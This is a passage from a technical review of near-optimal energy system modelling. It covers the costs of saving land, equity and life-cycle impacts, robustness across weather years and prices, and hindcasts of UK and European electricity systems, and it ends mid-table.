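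Chen (2022), in *Emerging challenges in the energy transition in Northern Europe*, ran this search on a model of electricity and heat in 2040. The least-cost design has 588 GW of solar and 448 GW of onshore wind but only 44 GW of offshore wind. It uses 1.2% of the land for energy production, four times today's share. Spending 1% more cuts that area by 16%, and spending 10% more cuts it by 60%. Dividing the extra yearly cost by the land saved gives about €200,000 per square kilometer for the 1% increase and €550,000 for the 10% increase.

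The second figure is an average, so it understates the cost of the later savings. The first percent of extra cost saves 16 points of land, and the next nine save 44, or just under 5 points each. These later savings cost about €650,000 per square kilometer, more than three times as much as the first ones. A planner deciding whether to go from 1% to 10% should compare the benefit with this higher figure. According to Chen, even the lower figure is well above the market price of land that nobody can build on.

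A government could also use these prices to bring about such a design. The design that saves the most land for a given budget is also the cheapest design in a model that charges for land at the right rate. Similarly, Finke, Esser and colleagues prove in *Modelling to generate alternatives for the energy transition* that near-optimal designs are equivalent to the outcomes of a competitive market with an intervention such as a capacity subsidy.

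### Whose land?

The journal version of the northern European study, *Balancing GHG Mitigation and Land-use Conflicts* (2022), has slightly different results. Allowing costs to rise by up to 10% reduces the land area by 58%, mainly by moving wind power offshore. Nuclear power is another option if planners want to spare the sea as well. Offshore wind and nuclear both carry a higher risk of missing the climate targets through delays.

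Where land is saved depends on how the land objective is defined. In Chen's least-cost design, energy production uses 3% to 4% of the land in Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% in Latvia, Sweden and Norway. Minimizing the total area brings every country to 2% or less. Chen also minimized the sum of each country's use as a share of its suitable land, excluding farmland and forest. The Nordic countries then move much of their capacity offshore, while the United Kingdom keeps some onshore wind and solar. Under another objective, EcoSystem, the United Kingdom moves capacity offshore and the Nordic countries keep their onshore wind.

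Saving land in one state can also shift development to others. In the American West, *Power of Place*, a technical report on California, finds that protecting land raises the cost of clean electricity, mostly because it leaves fewer sites for wind. Buying wind and solar power from other western states can more than offset the added cost, but it requires many more transmission lines and can use more land where protections are weak. In Oregon Energy Strategy's *Alternative Scenarios*, limiting generation within the state reduces the land needed for development by 15% in 2035 and 31% in 2050. Customers pay more, Oregon gains fewer jobs, and the state imports more electricity over new lines. The modelers didn't calculate the land for those lines, so the 31% overstates the net saving. Neither study searched within a fixed cost slack, so their savings aren't directly comparable with Chen's.

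### A fairer spread of power plants

To include fairness in a model, researchers need to quantify it, and many use the Gini coefficient, which economists apply to incomes. They rank regions from the lowest output per unit of demand to the highest, then plot the regions' cumulative share of output against their cumulative share of demand. If every region produced what it used, the plot would be a diagonal line. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the plot and that diagonal, so 0 means an even spread, and values near 1 mean that a tiny part of the country produces everything. Suppose that all the wind farms in the two-source country are in the north, which uses 75 TWh of electricity, and all the solar farms are in the south, which uses 25 TWh. The all-wind plan then has a Gini coefficient of 0.25, while a plan with 25 TWh of solar has a coefficient of 0 and costs 1% more.

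In real countries, it can be much harder to spread renewable generation evenly at a small extra cost. *Distributional trade-offs between regionally equitable and cost-efficient allocation of renewable electricity generation* (Sasse and Trutnevyte, 2019) models 2,258 Swiss municipalities in 2035. It generates 2,000 designs that cost up to 20% more than the least-cost design and selects the one that spreads renewable generation most evenly by population. That design costs 10.1 Swiss cents per kilowatt-hour, 18% more than the least-cost design at 8.5. Investment in small-scale renewables rises from 10.0 to 24.5 billion francs.

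Sasse and Trutnevyte describe the gain as a 50% increase in equity, from 28.6% to 43.1%, where equity is 100% minus the Gini coefficient. The same change lowers the Gini coefficient by a fifth, from 0.71 to 0.57. Both descriptions are correct, but they would probably give a reader different impressions of what the 18% extra cost buys.

The extra money pays for more than fairness. The fairest design gets 20% of its electricity from solar panels, compared with 8% in the cheapest, because roofs are available wherever people live. Its renewable output, excluding hydropower, can exceed the national target by 75%. The model ignores grid and storage costs and matches supply with demand only over the whole year, so the true extra cost of fairness could be higher or lower than 18%.

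Sasse and Trutnevyte cite a German study by Drechsler and colleagues in which spreading wind and ground-mounted solar evenly costs only 2% more than the cheapest layout. Wind and sun are more evenly distributed in Germany than in Switzerland, so moving a plant loses less output. The study left out the rest of the electricity mix.

Neumann (2021), in *Costs of regional equity and autarky in a renewable European power system*, used a 200-region model of a fully renewable Europe that includes the grid and storage. He required each country or region to produce a minimum share of its own yearly demand and solved for the lowest cost, rather than fixing the budget and looking for the fairest design.

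| Requirement | Extra cost if it applies to each country | Extra cost if it applies to each region |
|---|---|---|
| Produce half of yearly demand | Not stated | 5% |
| Produce 80% of yearly demand | Under 2% | Not stated |
| Produce all of yearly demand | Under 4% | 18% |
| Do without power from outside at all times | 33% to 45% | 82% to 110% |

Countries can generate as much power as they use over a year at little extra cost because they can still trade hour by hour. Cutting that trade costs roughly ten times as much. For regions, going halfway to full annual balance adds 5% to costs and going the rest of the way adds another 13%, as expected from convexity. National balance also leaves generation unevenly spread within each country, so it would do little for residents who feel their village has too many turbines.

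*Trade-offs between geographic scale, cost, and infrastructure requirements for fully renewable electricity* estimates that supplying a fully renewable Europe at national scale or below adds 20% or less to the cost. This requires a grid about as large as today's, with more capacity across borders, to even out fluctuations. Import dependence is therefore inexpensive to reduce as a yearly total but very expensive to eliminate. Similarly, Finke and Bertsch (2022) found that a household can cut its energy imports from public grids by 70%, but at 20% higher cost.

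Neumann and Brown used Gini coefficients to measure how evenly their European designs spread generation. Designs with less grid expansion spread it much more evenly for a limited extra cost, while those with less storage tended to spread it less evenly. Neumann and Brown weren't searching for fairness, so fairer designs may exist within the same budget.

### Water, metals and other life-cycle impacts

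Mining the metals and making the panels for a system with no net emissions still does damage. *The optimal is not always the best* (de Tomás-Pascual, Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) estimates the impacts of 260 designs for a carbon-neutral Portugal in 2050, all within 10% of the least cost. It uses life-cycle assessment, which adds up the effects of making and running equipment, and covers climate change, land use, water use, toxicity to ecosystems, and use of scarce materials.

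The least-cost design uses more land than at least three-quarters of the alternatives and more water than about three-quarters. Its climate impact is in the middle of the group, and its toxicity and material impacts are lower than most. The alternatives cost up to 10% more, and their impacts range from 50% lower to 350% higher than those of the least-cost design, so choosing one without checking its impacts could do much more environmental harm.

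Designs with the most wind and the least solar did better than those with the most solar and the least wind. Designs with the most batteries did badly on every measure. Solar panels raise water use because making their silicon takes a lot of water, and batteries raise the use of scarce materials, mainly lithium, nickel and cobalt. The least-cost design may have a reasonable amount of each technology and still do poorly on one measure.

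The team also asked whether a varied mix is cleaner. They measured variety with the Gini-Simpson index,

D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of electricity from technology i. An even split between two sources scores 0.5, and a 90:10 split scores 0.18. More varied designs had higher impacts on all five measures, with rank correlations from 0.39 for materials to 0.67 for toxicity. The reason is specific to the technologies. The least varied designs consist mostly of wind power, and the most varied ones replace much of it with solar, batteries and imports. In a country whose dominant cheap source was dirtier than the alternatives, variety would presumably help. Variety may also make a system more resilient, so a planner might accept some extra impact for it.

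De Tomás-Pascual and colleagues report high uncertainty in the impact estimates and didn't adjust the material needs of individual technologies for progress by 2050. Most of the 260 designs come from searches that minimized or maximized one technology, so the rank of the least-cost design and the correlations could be different in an even sample of cheap designs.

How land use is measured can change which plans appear to save land. In a study of northern Europe, saving land meant building less onshore wind, but in a study of Portugal, designs with more onshore wind tended to do better on land use. The studies probably differ in whether they count the ground between turbines, which farmers can still use.

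### Naming the objective or scoring afterwards

Chen and Neumann told the solver what they wanted before it ran. The Swiss and Portuguese teams generated designs first and scored them afterwards.

The first route is multi-objective optimization. A common procedure caps the second objective at a series of levels and minimizes cost at each one. The results form the Pareto front, the trade-off curve that Brill thought could leave out the best plan. Its slope is the cost of improving the second objective by one more unit. For the power sector in western and southern Europe in 2050, Finke and Bertsch found that emissions can fall by up to 90% before avoiding another tonne of carbon dioxide costs more than €100.

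This method finds the best value the model allows, but only for objectives that someone has already expressed as numbers. Scoring a list of designs afterwards also works for concerns that come up later, and for calculations too complicated to put in the solver. However, it only finds the best design on the list, which may be far from the best possible one.

In the two-source country with 2% slack, minimizing and maximizing solar gives the all-wind plan and the even split. In the even split, the south produces twice what it uses, and the Gini coefficient is 0.25, the same as for all wind. A researcher who scored only these two designs would conclude that spending 2% more can't make the system fairer. But requiring each region to cover its own demand gives the balanced plan, which costs 1% extra. Searching for extremes misses this plan because the Gini coefficient isn't a weighted sum, so its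 best value can lie in the interior of the near-optimal space. Scoring blends of the two designs as well would fix the problem here.

The best value for land or imports lies at a corner, but the search still has to find that corner. Lombardi and colleagues warn that even around 200 alternatives may be too few to rule out a particular kind of design near the optimum.

A search for alternatives can also waste money. Suppose the solver minimizes solar in the two-source country with 2% slack. The least-cost plan has no solar, but neither does the plan with 102 TWh of wind, which spends €100 million on electricity that nobody uses. The solver could return either. Bergup and colleagues prevent this by adding a small reward for unspent money:

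maximize wᵀDx + δs subject to cᵀx + s = (1 + ε)C* and s ≥ 0

together with the original constraints. Here s is the part of the budget left over, and δ is a number small enough to matter only in a tie. Without such a term, a study can overstate what an improvement costs.

### Searching near the whole trade-off curve

Finke, Kachirayil and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling to generate near-Pareto-optimal alternatives (MGPA)*, combine the two routes in four steps:

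1. Choose the objectives, such as cost and emissions, and the variables that should differ between designs.
2. Compute the Pareto front.
3. Decide how far from the front a design may lie.
4. Search for varied designs within that distance.

In step 3, for instance, a modeler could take a point on the front with cost C₁ and emissions E₁, search for varied designs that cost at most 1.05C₁ and emit at most 1.05E₁, and repeat this for other points on the front. The Belgian study that treated cost and energy use as joint objectives defined its near-optimal space in a similar way.

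Ordinary MGA can miss designs that cut emissions deeply. Such a design may cost 25% more than the cheapest one, so a search with 10% slack excludes it and anything similar. Lombardi and colleagues likewise say that the slack must be large enough to include trade-offs far from the economic optimum. Searching along the front reaches these designs without also admitting every wasteful design that costs 25% more.

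Finke and colleagues applied the method to household electricity and heat in German municipalities, with cost and emissions as the objectives. They report more varied ways to cut emissions than the front alone offers. But ten points on the front with 16 searches around each would take 160 solves, on top of those for the front itself. Finke and colleagues caution that the added complexity isn't always necessary.

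### Best cases and combined gains

Most of the gains above are the largest that a search could find. The 58% cut in land use in northern Europe requires spending the entire 10% cost increase on that goal, and a planner who spends it on something else may save no land at all. A study of 650 regions in six central European countries also reports extremes. In a University of Geneva press release, Jan-Philipp Sasse explains that his team "selected the three most extreme scenarios" out of more than 100 to highlight the trade-offs. This is a reasonable way to show how far a system can move, but it doesn't show what a typical design would deliver.

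Gains on different objectives may also conflict, because each one favors different equipment:

| Goal | What the design builds more of | What it builds less of |
|---|---|---|
| Less land in northern Europe (Chen) | Offshore wind, nuclear | Onshore wind, solar |
| Even output across European regions (Neumann) | Onshore wind, solar, hydrogen storage | Offshore wind, power lines |
| Even output across Swiss municipalities (Sasse and Trutnevyte) | Rooftop solar | Other sources |
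| Lower life-cycle impact in Portugal (de Tomás-Pascual and colleagues) | Wind | Solar, batteries |

Saving land and improving fairness are nearly opposing goals in the first two rows, but such conflicts aren't universal. The Portuguese team found no significant trade-offs among its five environmental measures. Rooftop panels take no extra land, so Switzerland could spread its generation without using up fields.

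Splitting the extra budget between two goals doesn't guarantee half of each gain. For example, if one design within 10% of the lowest cost uses 58% less land than the cheapest design, and the fairest design within the same limit uses 40% more, their average stays within the budget but saves only 9% of the land. A planner who wants both gains has to include both goals in the same search, for example by capping land use and then looking for the fairest design that remains.

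## Do near-optimal designs hold up when weather, costs and demand vary?

Most of the ranges so far come from models with one set of prices, one demand forecast and one weather year (a historical year of wind, sun, temperature and river-flow data). A design within 5% of the least cost under those inputs may be much more expensive under others, or may leave people without power. Most studies still use a single weather year, according to *Designing a sector-coupled European energy system* (2024), because solving a detailed planning model with decades of data takes a great deal of computation.

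A change in prices affects what a finished system costs and how far that is above the cheapest alternative, a gap decision theorists call regret, but it never stops the system from working. A calm winter or a higher demand forecast can make the same design fail, because weather and demand appear in the model's constraints.

### A worked example with two years

Take the two-source country again, which needs 100 TWh a year, and suppose that all its costs go into building plants. Wind farms that produce 1 TWh in a normal year cost €50 million a year, and solar parks with the same output cost €52 million. In a calm year, wind farms produce 10% less than normal. In a cloudy year, solar parks do. With w and s for the normal output of the plants, the country needs

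0.9w + s ≥ 100 in the calm year and w + 0.9s ≥ 100 in the cloudy year

A planner with data only from the calm year builds only solar, which leaves the country 10 TWh short in the cloudy year. If the data cover only the cloudy year, the planner builds only wind, and the country runs short in the calm year.

Grochowicz, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2022), in *Intersecting near-optimal spaces*, introduced a way to find plans that work in both years. They map the near-optimal space for each year separately, keep only the plans found in all of them, and choose a point in the middle of what remains. They measure the slack from the least cost in the most expensive year. In this example that is the calm year, at €5,200 million, so a 5% slack allows plans costing up to €5,460 million in either year.

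The plans that meet both requirements under this cap form a triangle, with 41 to 81 TWh of wind and 27 to 66 TWh of solar. The triangle covers 18% of the calm year's near-optimal space and 12% of the cloudy year's.

| Plan | Wind (TWh) | Solar (TWh) | Cost (€ million) | Supply, calm year | Supply, cloudy year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the calm year | 0 | 100 | 5,200 | 100 | 90 |
| Cheapest for the cloudy year | 100 | 0 | 5,000 | 90 | 100 |
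| Cheapest that works in both | 52.6 | 52.6 | 5,368 | 100 | 100 |
| Central point | 53.1 | 53.1 | 5,414 | 100.9 | 100.9 |

The cheapest plan that works in both years costs 3.2% more than the calm-year optimum, so with a 3% slack the two spaces do not overlap. That plan also has no margin, so a single unfinished wind farm would leave the country short. The central point, or Chebyshev center, is the center of the largest circle that fits inside the triangle. With the plan at that point, the country could build 0.6 TWh less of either source than planned and still have enough power in both years.

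### Forty-one years of European weather

Grochowicz and colleagues applied this to the European power system with weather from 1980 to 2020. Their model has roughly one location per country and three-hour steps, and carbon dioxide emissions are 95% below 1990 levels. Today's grid, hydropower and nuclear plants stay in place, and demand follows each year's temperatures.

The results of a least-cost model depend heavily on the weather year used. The optimal system costs €121 billion a year with 2020 weather and €152 billion with 1985 weather, and its onshore wind capacity differs by up to 243 GW between years.

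The researchers compared designs by yearly spending on solar, onshore wind, offshore wind, gas turbines and new power lines. They mapped each year's space by running 160 searches and building a convex hull from known designs. The 41 spaces overlap when costs are capped at 5% above the 1985 optimum, or about €160 billion, and they still overlap when the cap is 2.5% above it. From the central point of the overlap, spending can shift by €3.4 billion a year in any direction and remain within all 41 spaces.

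The central design has more onshore wind, solar, gas turbines and power lines than most single-year optima, and less offshore wind. Despite the extra gas turbines, it burns less gas because the added wind and solar cover ordinary days, so it emits only 48% of what the cap allows. Its average cost over the 41 years is about €146 billion.

A single model covering all 41 years produces a cheaper design, at €137 billion. By these rounded figures, the central design costs about 7% more, although Grochowicz and colleagues also report robust designs less than 5% above this optimum. The single model took one to two days to solve and used 134 GB of memory. The separate searches took about as long on 64 processor cores, but each needed at most about 4 GB, and together they produce a map of the options instead of one design.

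### From totals to plants on the map

A point in the common space gives only five totals. The model might meet those totals with turbines in Britain for one year's weather and in Poland for another's, but a real system can't move its turbines between years. Grochowicz and colleagues therefore tried three ways of turning the central totals into one fixed design. As a baseline, they scaled up the 1985 optimum until it cost as much to build as the best of the three.

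They then ran each design through all 41 years, with the same operating budget, and counted the demand that it could not meet within that budget:

| How the design places its plants | Model size | Unmet demand | Equivalent in average demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best placement for all 41 years together | 41 years at once | 0% | None |
| Best placement for 1985 | One year | 0.032% | 3 hours a year |
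| Average of the best placements for each year | 41 separate years | 0.081% | 7 hours a year |
| Baseline: 1985 optimum, scaled up | One year | 0.090% | 8 hours a year |

These figures include power that the system could have supplied by exceeding its budget. With no limit on operating costs, each of the robust designs can serve practically all demand.

The baseline did almost as well as the averaged design, so much of the protection comes from planning for a hard year and spending more. The intersection improves on this mainly by showing where extra money helps most. The optimal designs for 1985 and 1987 already lie inside the intersection and can meet demand in all 41 years with negligible shortages, but single-year optima generally can't do so reliably.

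An out-of-sample test runs a finished design through years that were not used to plan it. The 1985 optimum was planned using a single year and passed when run through 40 others, which is a true out-of-sample test. The test of the central design is weaker because all 41 years helped to set its totals. Grochowicz and colleagues note that Pickering's team, whose designs for Europe's whole energy system came mainly from one weather year, also checked its results against eight more.

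Out-of-sample tests need much less computation than intersections because they rerun only the operation of each design. Lombardi and colleagues describe studies that first narrow a long list of alternatives, either by asking stakeholders or by grouping similar designs, and then test only the most promising ones. These tests can reject weak designs but can't find stronger ones missing from the list. Lombardi and colleagues recommend combining MGA with stochastic programming and robust optimization, which include several possible futures in the search, but say that researchers have yet to explore this.

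### When nobody knows the prices

In *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems*, Neumann and Brown (2021) tested how uncertain prices affect a fully renewable European power system. They drew 500 sets of prices for onshore wind, offshore wind, solar, batteries and hydrogen storage, treating every value in the Danish Energy Agency's range for 2050 as equally likely. Batteries have the widest relative range, from €316 to €1,306 per kilowatt.

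Each set of prices needed 101 solves. One found the least-cost design, 70 minimized and maximized seven totals at five levels of slack, and 30 explored pairs of technologies. At about five hours per solve, the detailed model with 128 regions would have taken some 250,000 hours for all 500 sets. So the researchers split the work:

1. They ran all 50,500 solves on a smaller model, with 37 regions and four-hour steps, which took about five minutes each.
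2. For each result, such as the least wind capacity at 4% slack, they fitted a polynomial that predicts it from the five prices.
3. They ran the detailed model for only 15 sets of prices, or 1,515 solves.
4. They fitted a simple linear correction to the difference between the two models and added it to the polynomial.

The whole procedure took about 12,000 hours of solving, a twentieth of the full amount, and the formulas then produce results for any set of prices almost instantly. On 100 price sets that the researchers had held back for testing, the average error was below 4% for most totals but larger for offshore wind and batteries, which some designs barely use. The researchers tested only least-cost results from the small model and assumed that the formulas for near-optimal designs would be about as accurate.

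Least-cost systems range from €160 billion to €220 billion a year, depending on the prices. To see which options remain under most prices, Neumann and Brown counted the share of price sets for which a given capacity is possible within the slack. The journal version, *Broad ranges of investment configurations for renewable power systems* (2023), reports these results:

| Option | Slack | Under how many price sets it is possible |
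|---|---|---|
| 900 GW of wind | 3% | Nearly all |
| Any amount of solar from 100 to 1,000 GW | 8% | 90% |
| No batteries | 4% | 90% |
| No hydrogen storage | 8% | 25%, when batteries are very cheap |
| No onshore wind | 8% | Few |
| Less than 600 GW of wind in total | 8% | Few |

Grid expansion hardly depends on these prices, perhaps partly because Neumann and Brown did not vary the price of the lines themselves. Within 8% of the least cost, Europe can add 30% to its grid or triple it.

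In the researchers' 2019 study, the system could drop onshore wind at 4% slack but offshore wind only at 7.5%. In the newer study, it can probably drop offshore wind at 4%, but it can seldom drop onshore wind even at 8%. The likely reason is that the price forecasts differed. Onshore wind cost about €118 per kilowatt a year in the 2019 study, which is more than the newer study's highest onshore price of €109. Offshore wind cost between €165 and €178, no more than the newer study's lowest offshore price. In both studies, Europe needed some wind power.

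An amount of solar is in the 90% range if some near-optimal design has that much under 90% of the price sets. The rest of the design can differ from one price set to the next, with cheap batteries in one case and more wind in another. A government that has to order turbines before it knows the price of batteries cannot adapt in this way, so it has less freedom than the table suggests. The intersection method avoids this problem for the totals it tracks because it requires the same values in every case.

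### Regional freedom and European freedom

van Greevenbroek, Grochowicz and colleagues (2023), in *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility*, intersected spaces that differ in weather, prices and land. Their model covers all energy use in a net-zero Europe in 2050. They chose three difficult weather years, 1985, 1987 and 2010, and paired each with four sets of assumptions: standard ones, solar 39% more expensive, wind 24% more expensive, and a third as much land for solar parks. This gives 12 scenarios. For each of seven regions, such as Germany or the Nordic countries, they mapped spending on solar, onshore wind, offshore wind and hydrogen equipment inside the region and in the rest of Europe. At 450 searches per space, the study took 37,800 solves.

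With 5% slack, every design that works in all 12 scenarios requires spending at least €60 billion a year on onshore wind (roughly 500 GW), €60 billion on solar (roughly 1,250 GW) and €34 billion on hydrogen across Europe. Individual regions have much more freedom. Most can do without onshore wind or without solar. The exceptions are the area around the Adriatic, which needs solar, and Germany and the British Isles, which need wind but can build it onshore or offshore. Any one region can leave out hydrogen equipment.

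Part of this regional minimum comes from a rule that each country must produce at least 75% of its energy over the year. The researchers added the rule to exclude designs in which a region relies mostly on imports.

Van Greevenbroek and colleagues also measured how much one region's choices affect the others. They fixed the region's spending on a technology and averaged the widths of the four ranges left for the rest of Europe. Low spending on solar in Iberia or the Adriatic narrows these ranges sharply, because few other places have both cheap solar power and enough land. Low spending on solar in France or northern Europe has little effect. Spending an extra €35 billion a year on wind and solar in Germany, about 4% of total system cost, greatly widens the options elsewhere. Europe as a whole therefore has an interest in how much Germany builds, even though Germany could build less and stay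 within the cost cap.

The common points in this study are spending levels, which weakens the claim that a single plan works under all the prices. Spending €60 billion a year on solar buys about 1,250 GW at the standard price but only about 900 GW when solar costs 39% more. A robust point is therefore a budget that works in every scenario, though the capacity it buys varies.

### How far the guarantee extends

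If every case has its own cap of (1 + ε) times its own least cost, a design in the intersection has a regret of at most ε in each case. The two European intersection studies instead use one cap for all cases, based on the most expensive. The limit on regret in case i is then

(1 + ε) × C*max / C*ᵢ − 1

where C*ᵢ is the least cost in that case and C*max is the highest of these least costs. For the weather of 2020, this comes to 32%, even though the slack is 5%. The actual regret should be smaller because the system burns less gas in a mild year. In the worked example, separate caps of 5% leave no common plan at all, and the slack would have to be 7.4%. A system that can handle the worst year is bound to look extravagant in the best one.

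The intersection's guarantee covers only the cases the planner included and averages of those cases. In a calm, cloudy year with wind and solar each 10% below normal, which is outside that range, the central plan in the worked example supplies only 95.5 TWh. A year with wind and solar each 5% below normal is covered, because averaging the two operating schedules gives a workable one. But an hour-by-hour average of two real years is smoother than either, so covering averages doesn't protect against the extremes that planners worry about.

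With a fixed cap, each new case can only shrink the common space or leave it unchanged. How much it shrinks depends far more on which cases the planner adds than on how many. In the weather study, the near-optimal space for 2020 has 79 times the volume of the space for 1985. The common space has 79% of the volume of the 1985 space, so the other 40 years together remove only about a fifth of the 1985 space. The common space is 36% as large as the space for 1987 and between 1% and 10% as large as the space for any other year.

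Comparing volumes in five dimensions exaggerates the loss, since a shape with 1% of the volume can still be about 40% as wide in every direction. Missing the hard years still matters, though. A planner who picks ten of the 41 years at random has a 57% chance of missing both 1985 and 1987, and one who picks a single year at random has a 95% chance.

The regional study had a similar result with land. Removing the three scenarios that limit land for solar, a quarter of the total, lowers Europe's minimum spending on wind from €165.8 billion to €26.1 billion a year. The required wind capacity falls from about 1,300 GW to about 200 GW. Van Greevenbroek and colleagues call their selection "more of a starting point than a canonical selection".

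Knowing the difficult periods in advance would save most of the work of testing designs, but they can't be identified from weather records alone. *Using power system modelling outputs to identify weather-induced extreme events* (2023) instead looks for periods when one more unit of electricity is very expensive in the model, since these periods drive investment. The periods vary in length, and they depend on how storage and power lines interact with the weather, so different designs may have different difficult periods.

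There is no standard for how many weather years are enough. *Assessing the impact of weather-induced uncertainties in large-scale electricity systems* (2024) generated artificial weather years for a model of how Europe runs its power plants, and needed 947 of them to reach a standard error of 1%. That is the number needed for a precise estimate, and capturing rare extremes could take more. The historical record also contains only one sequence of years, and Grochowicz and colleagues point out that the record they used leaves out future climate change.

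Demand growth is the least studied of the three uncertainties. In the weather study, demand varies with temperature but grows by the same 13% in every case, and the demand forecast is fixed in both the price study and the regional one. The worked example suggests why this matters. With 5% slack and normal weather, the two-source country can afford at most 105 TWh, so no near-optimal plan for 100 TWh of demand can supply 110 TWh. If the country builds for 110 TWh and demand stays at 100, it will have spent 10% more than necessary.

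## Have real energy systems followed the least-cost path?

Modelers cannot yet check a plan for 2050 against events, but they can test their method on a past period. In a hindcast, they give the model that period's demand, prices and technologies, compute the least-cost path, and compare it with what the country actually built. The cost gap between the two is the most direct evidence on how much slack to allow, because it measures how far a real system's cost was above the minimum.

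An old forecast may have failed only because it assumed the wrong oil price. A hindcast removes most of that error by using actual prices. The modeler also calculates the cost of the real path with the model's own figures, so anything the model leaves out, such as the grid, is missing from the costs of both the real path and the optimal one. Some hindcasts test only how existing plants are run, as *Can Optimal Dispatch Models Recreate Reality?* (Karkossa, Saretta and colleagues, 2026) does for Europe's 2022 energy crisis. The evidence on slack comes from hindcasts of investment.

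### The United Kingdom, 1990 to 2014

*Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* (Trutnevyte, 2016) models UK electricity from 1990 to 2014. Its model, D-EXPANSE, covers the period in five five-year steps. It treats the country as one place with no grid and splits demand into three levels, from round-the-clock to peak. Demand and the retirement of old plants follow the historical record, so the model determines which new plants to build and how to run the whole fleet. It has all future prices and demand as inputs from the start, an assumption called perfect foresight.

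She ran the model with two discount rates. The lower one, 3.5%, is the rate that recent UK policy appraisals used, and 8% is the rate in UK energy studies from the 1990s. The table shows how far the cost of the real path exceeded the least cost:

| Discount rate | 1990–2004 | 1990–2014 | 1990–2014, range over 500 sets of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 5% | 16% | 13% to 23% |
| 8% | 5% | 12% | 9% to 17% |

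The excess by 2014 is smaller at the higher discount rate because much of it came late in the period, when a higher rate shrinks costs more. If the least-cost path had cost the same every year before discounting, both rows would put the real path's cost from 2005 to 2014 about 40% above it. Yearly costs surely varied, so this figure is rough, but it shows that the excess was not a steady percentage.

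For the last column, Trutnevyte drew technology costs, demand and some technical parameters at random from ranges around their historical values. In every run, the real path had cost more than the optimum by 2014. Up to 2004, the real path cost about 5% more in most runs, but in a few runs at the 3.5% rate it cost the same as the optimum or less. The real path can be cheaper in the early years because the model minimizes cost over all 25 years and may spend more early on to save later.

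Other papers often quote the result as 9–23%, which combines the lowest value at the 8% rate with the highest at the 3.5% rate. An earlier version of the study, *Does cost optimisation approximate the real-world energy transition?* (Trutnevyte, 2014), gave 17% for 1990 to 2010.

### Where the two paths parted

In the early 1990s, British companies built gas-fired plants so quickly that people called it the "dash for gas". The model built fewer gas plants and more coal and nuclear plants, because its inputs included the rise in gas prices after 2000. Trutnevyte attributes most of the excess cost to the choice of gas over coal and nuclear.

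The real and least-cost paths diverged again after 2005. Climate policy brought in wind and other renewable plants, which the least-cost solution avoided because they cost more and the model had no emissions limit. The model's inputs also included the fall in electricity demand after the 2008 economic crisis, so its total capacity shrank, while real companies kept building.

### Did the near-optimal range contain what happened?

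For each set of inputs, Trutnevyte also generated 500 near-optimal scenarios, using Efficient Random Generation. With the least-cost scenarios, this made 250,500 scenarios for 500 sets of inputs. The real path's investment cost and total cost fell within the range of all these scenarios, but not within the range of the least-cost scenarios alone. The least-cost scenarios matched the real path's greenhouse gas emissions in some runs but not in others, and the least-cost and near-optimal scenarios together did best.

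This is weaker evidence than it seems. She set the slack at 23% and 17%, the largest excess cost she had found at each of the two discount rates, so the real path's total cost was bound to fall within the cap. The results for investment cost and emissions are more informative because the cap doesn't guarantee them.

If the slack had been chosen in advance, the near-optimal space might well have excluded the real path. With 5% slack, a common starting value, the real path to 2014 falls outside the space in every run at both discount rates. With 10% slack, it still falls outside in every run at the 3.5% discount rate and in the main run at the 8% rate.

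The ranges were also wide, with the capacities of coal, gas, oil, nuclear and imports each varying by 10 to 40 gigawatts (GW) across the near-optimal scenarios. It is easier for these ranges to contain each real capacity separately than for one scenario to match the real combination, and Trutnevyte says a scenario would match history only by luck. She recommends using near-optimal scenarios to find limits, such as the least and most gas capacity the country might have.

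Most of her near-optimal scenarios cost exactly the maximum allowed, because many of the corners the search returns lie on the cost cap. In her cost plots, the optimum therefore sits outside the cloud of near-optimal scenarios.

### Thirty-one countries

Trutnevyte's group at the University of Geneva later extended the hindcast to the 27 EU countries, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway and Iceland, for 1990 to 2019. To find a standard way to measure error across so many countries and technologies, Wen, Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte (2022) compared 24 indicators in *Accuracy indicators for evaluating retrospective performance of energy system models*. They found that five of the indicators together were the most informative.

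One of the five is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error. In a common form, with mₜ for the model's value in year t, hₜ for the historical value and n for the number of years, it is

(100% / n) × Σ |mₜ − hₜ| / [(mₜ + hₜ) / 2]

If the model gives 5 GW and the country built 10 GW, the error for that year is 67%. It is also 67% if the model gives 10 GW and the country built 5 GW. An ordinary percentage error would be 50% in the first case and 100% in the second, so it would count overestimates more heavily. A second measure keeps the plus or minus sign to show whether the model is consistently too high or too low. The other measures use the median year instead of the average, the ratio between the two values, and growth.

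These measures can be large even when the real path cost only slightly more than the optimum, so the European results can't be converted into a slack. Suppose the two-source country built an even split of wind and solar while the model's optimum was all wind. The error for solar would be 200%, the highest possible value, although the real system cost only 2% more than the optimum.

In *Probabilistic uncertainty forecasting in electricity system models in 31 European countries* (2023), Wen, Jaxa-Rozen and colleagues used the errors to put ranges around the model's projections. They ran the model from successively later starting years and recorded how far it was from history one to 20 years ahead. The errors from 1990 to 2010 set the width of the ranges, and the years from 2011 to 2019 tested them. Only the earliest runs reach 20 years ahead, so the ranges for the longest projections, which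 matter most to planners, are based on the fewest errors. In their preliminary results, the best method varied by technology.

They scored the ranges on both accuracy and narrowness, since a wide enough range contains any outcome. For a range from l to u that should contain the outcome 90% of the time, the standard interval score is the width, u − l, plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome misses the range. Lower scores are better. If the outcome is 26 GW, a range of 10 to 40 GW contains it and scores 30, while a range of 20 to 25 GW misses it by 1 GW and scores 25. This score doesn't apply directly to near-optimal ranges, which have no probability attached, but the width of the ranges in the British result should still be checked.

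Wen and colleagues compared the least-cost pathways in these forecasts with history, so they did not test whether near-optimal ranges would have contained the real outcome in more countries. The British study remains the main evidence on that question.

### Why the real path cost more

Lombardi and colleagues read the British result mainly as a sign that people will pay extra for features they value. The dash for gas partly supports this reading. Trutnevyte cites a history of UK energy policy by Pearson and Watson, who say the regulator wanted new companies to compete with the dominant generators. The regulator let regional electricity companies pass the cost of power from new gas plants on to customers, despite evidence that those plants could cost more than the ones they replaced. Subsidies for renewables after 2005 also fit this reading.

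Adding such preferences to the model should then bring it closer to history. Crebas (2024), in *Integration of societal aspects in optimisation-based electricity system modelling*, tried this in a master's thesis with the 31-country model. He represented public acceptance with emission limits based on European targets and opinion surveys, and differences between investors with a separate cost of capital for each technology, country and year. He reports these results:

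| Addition to the model | Countries where the error fell |
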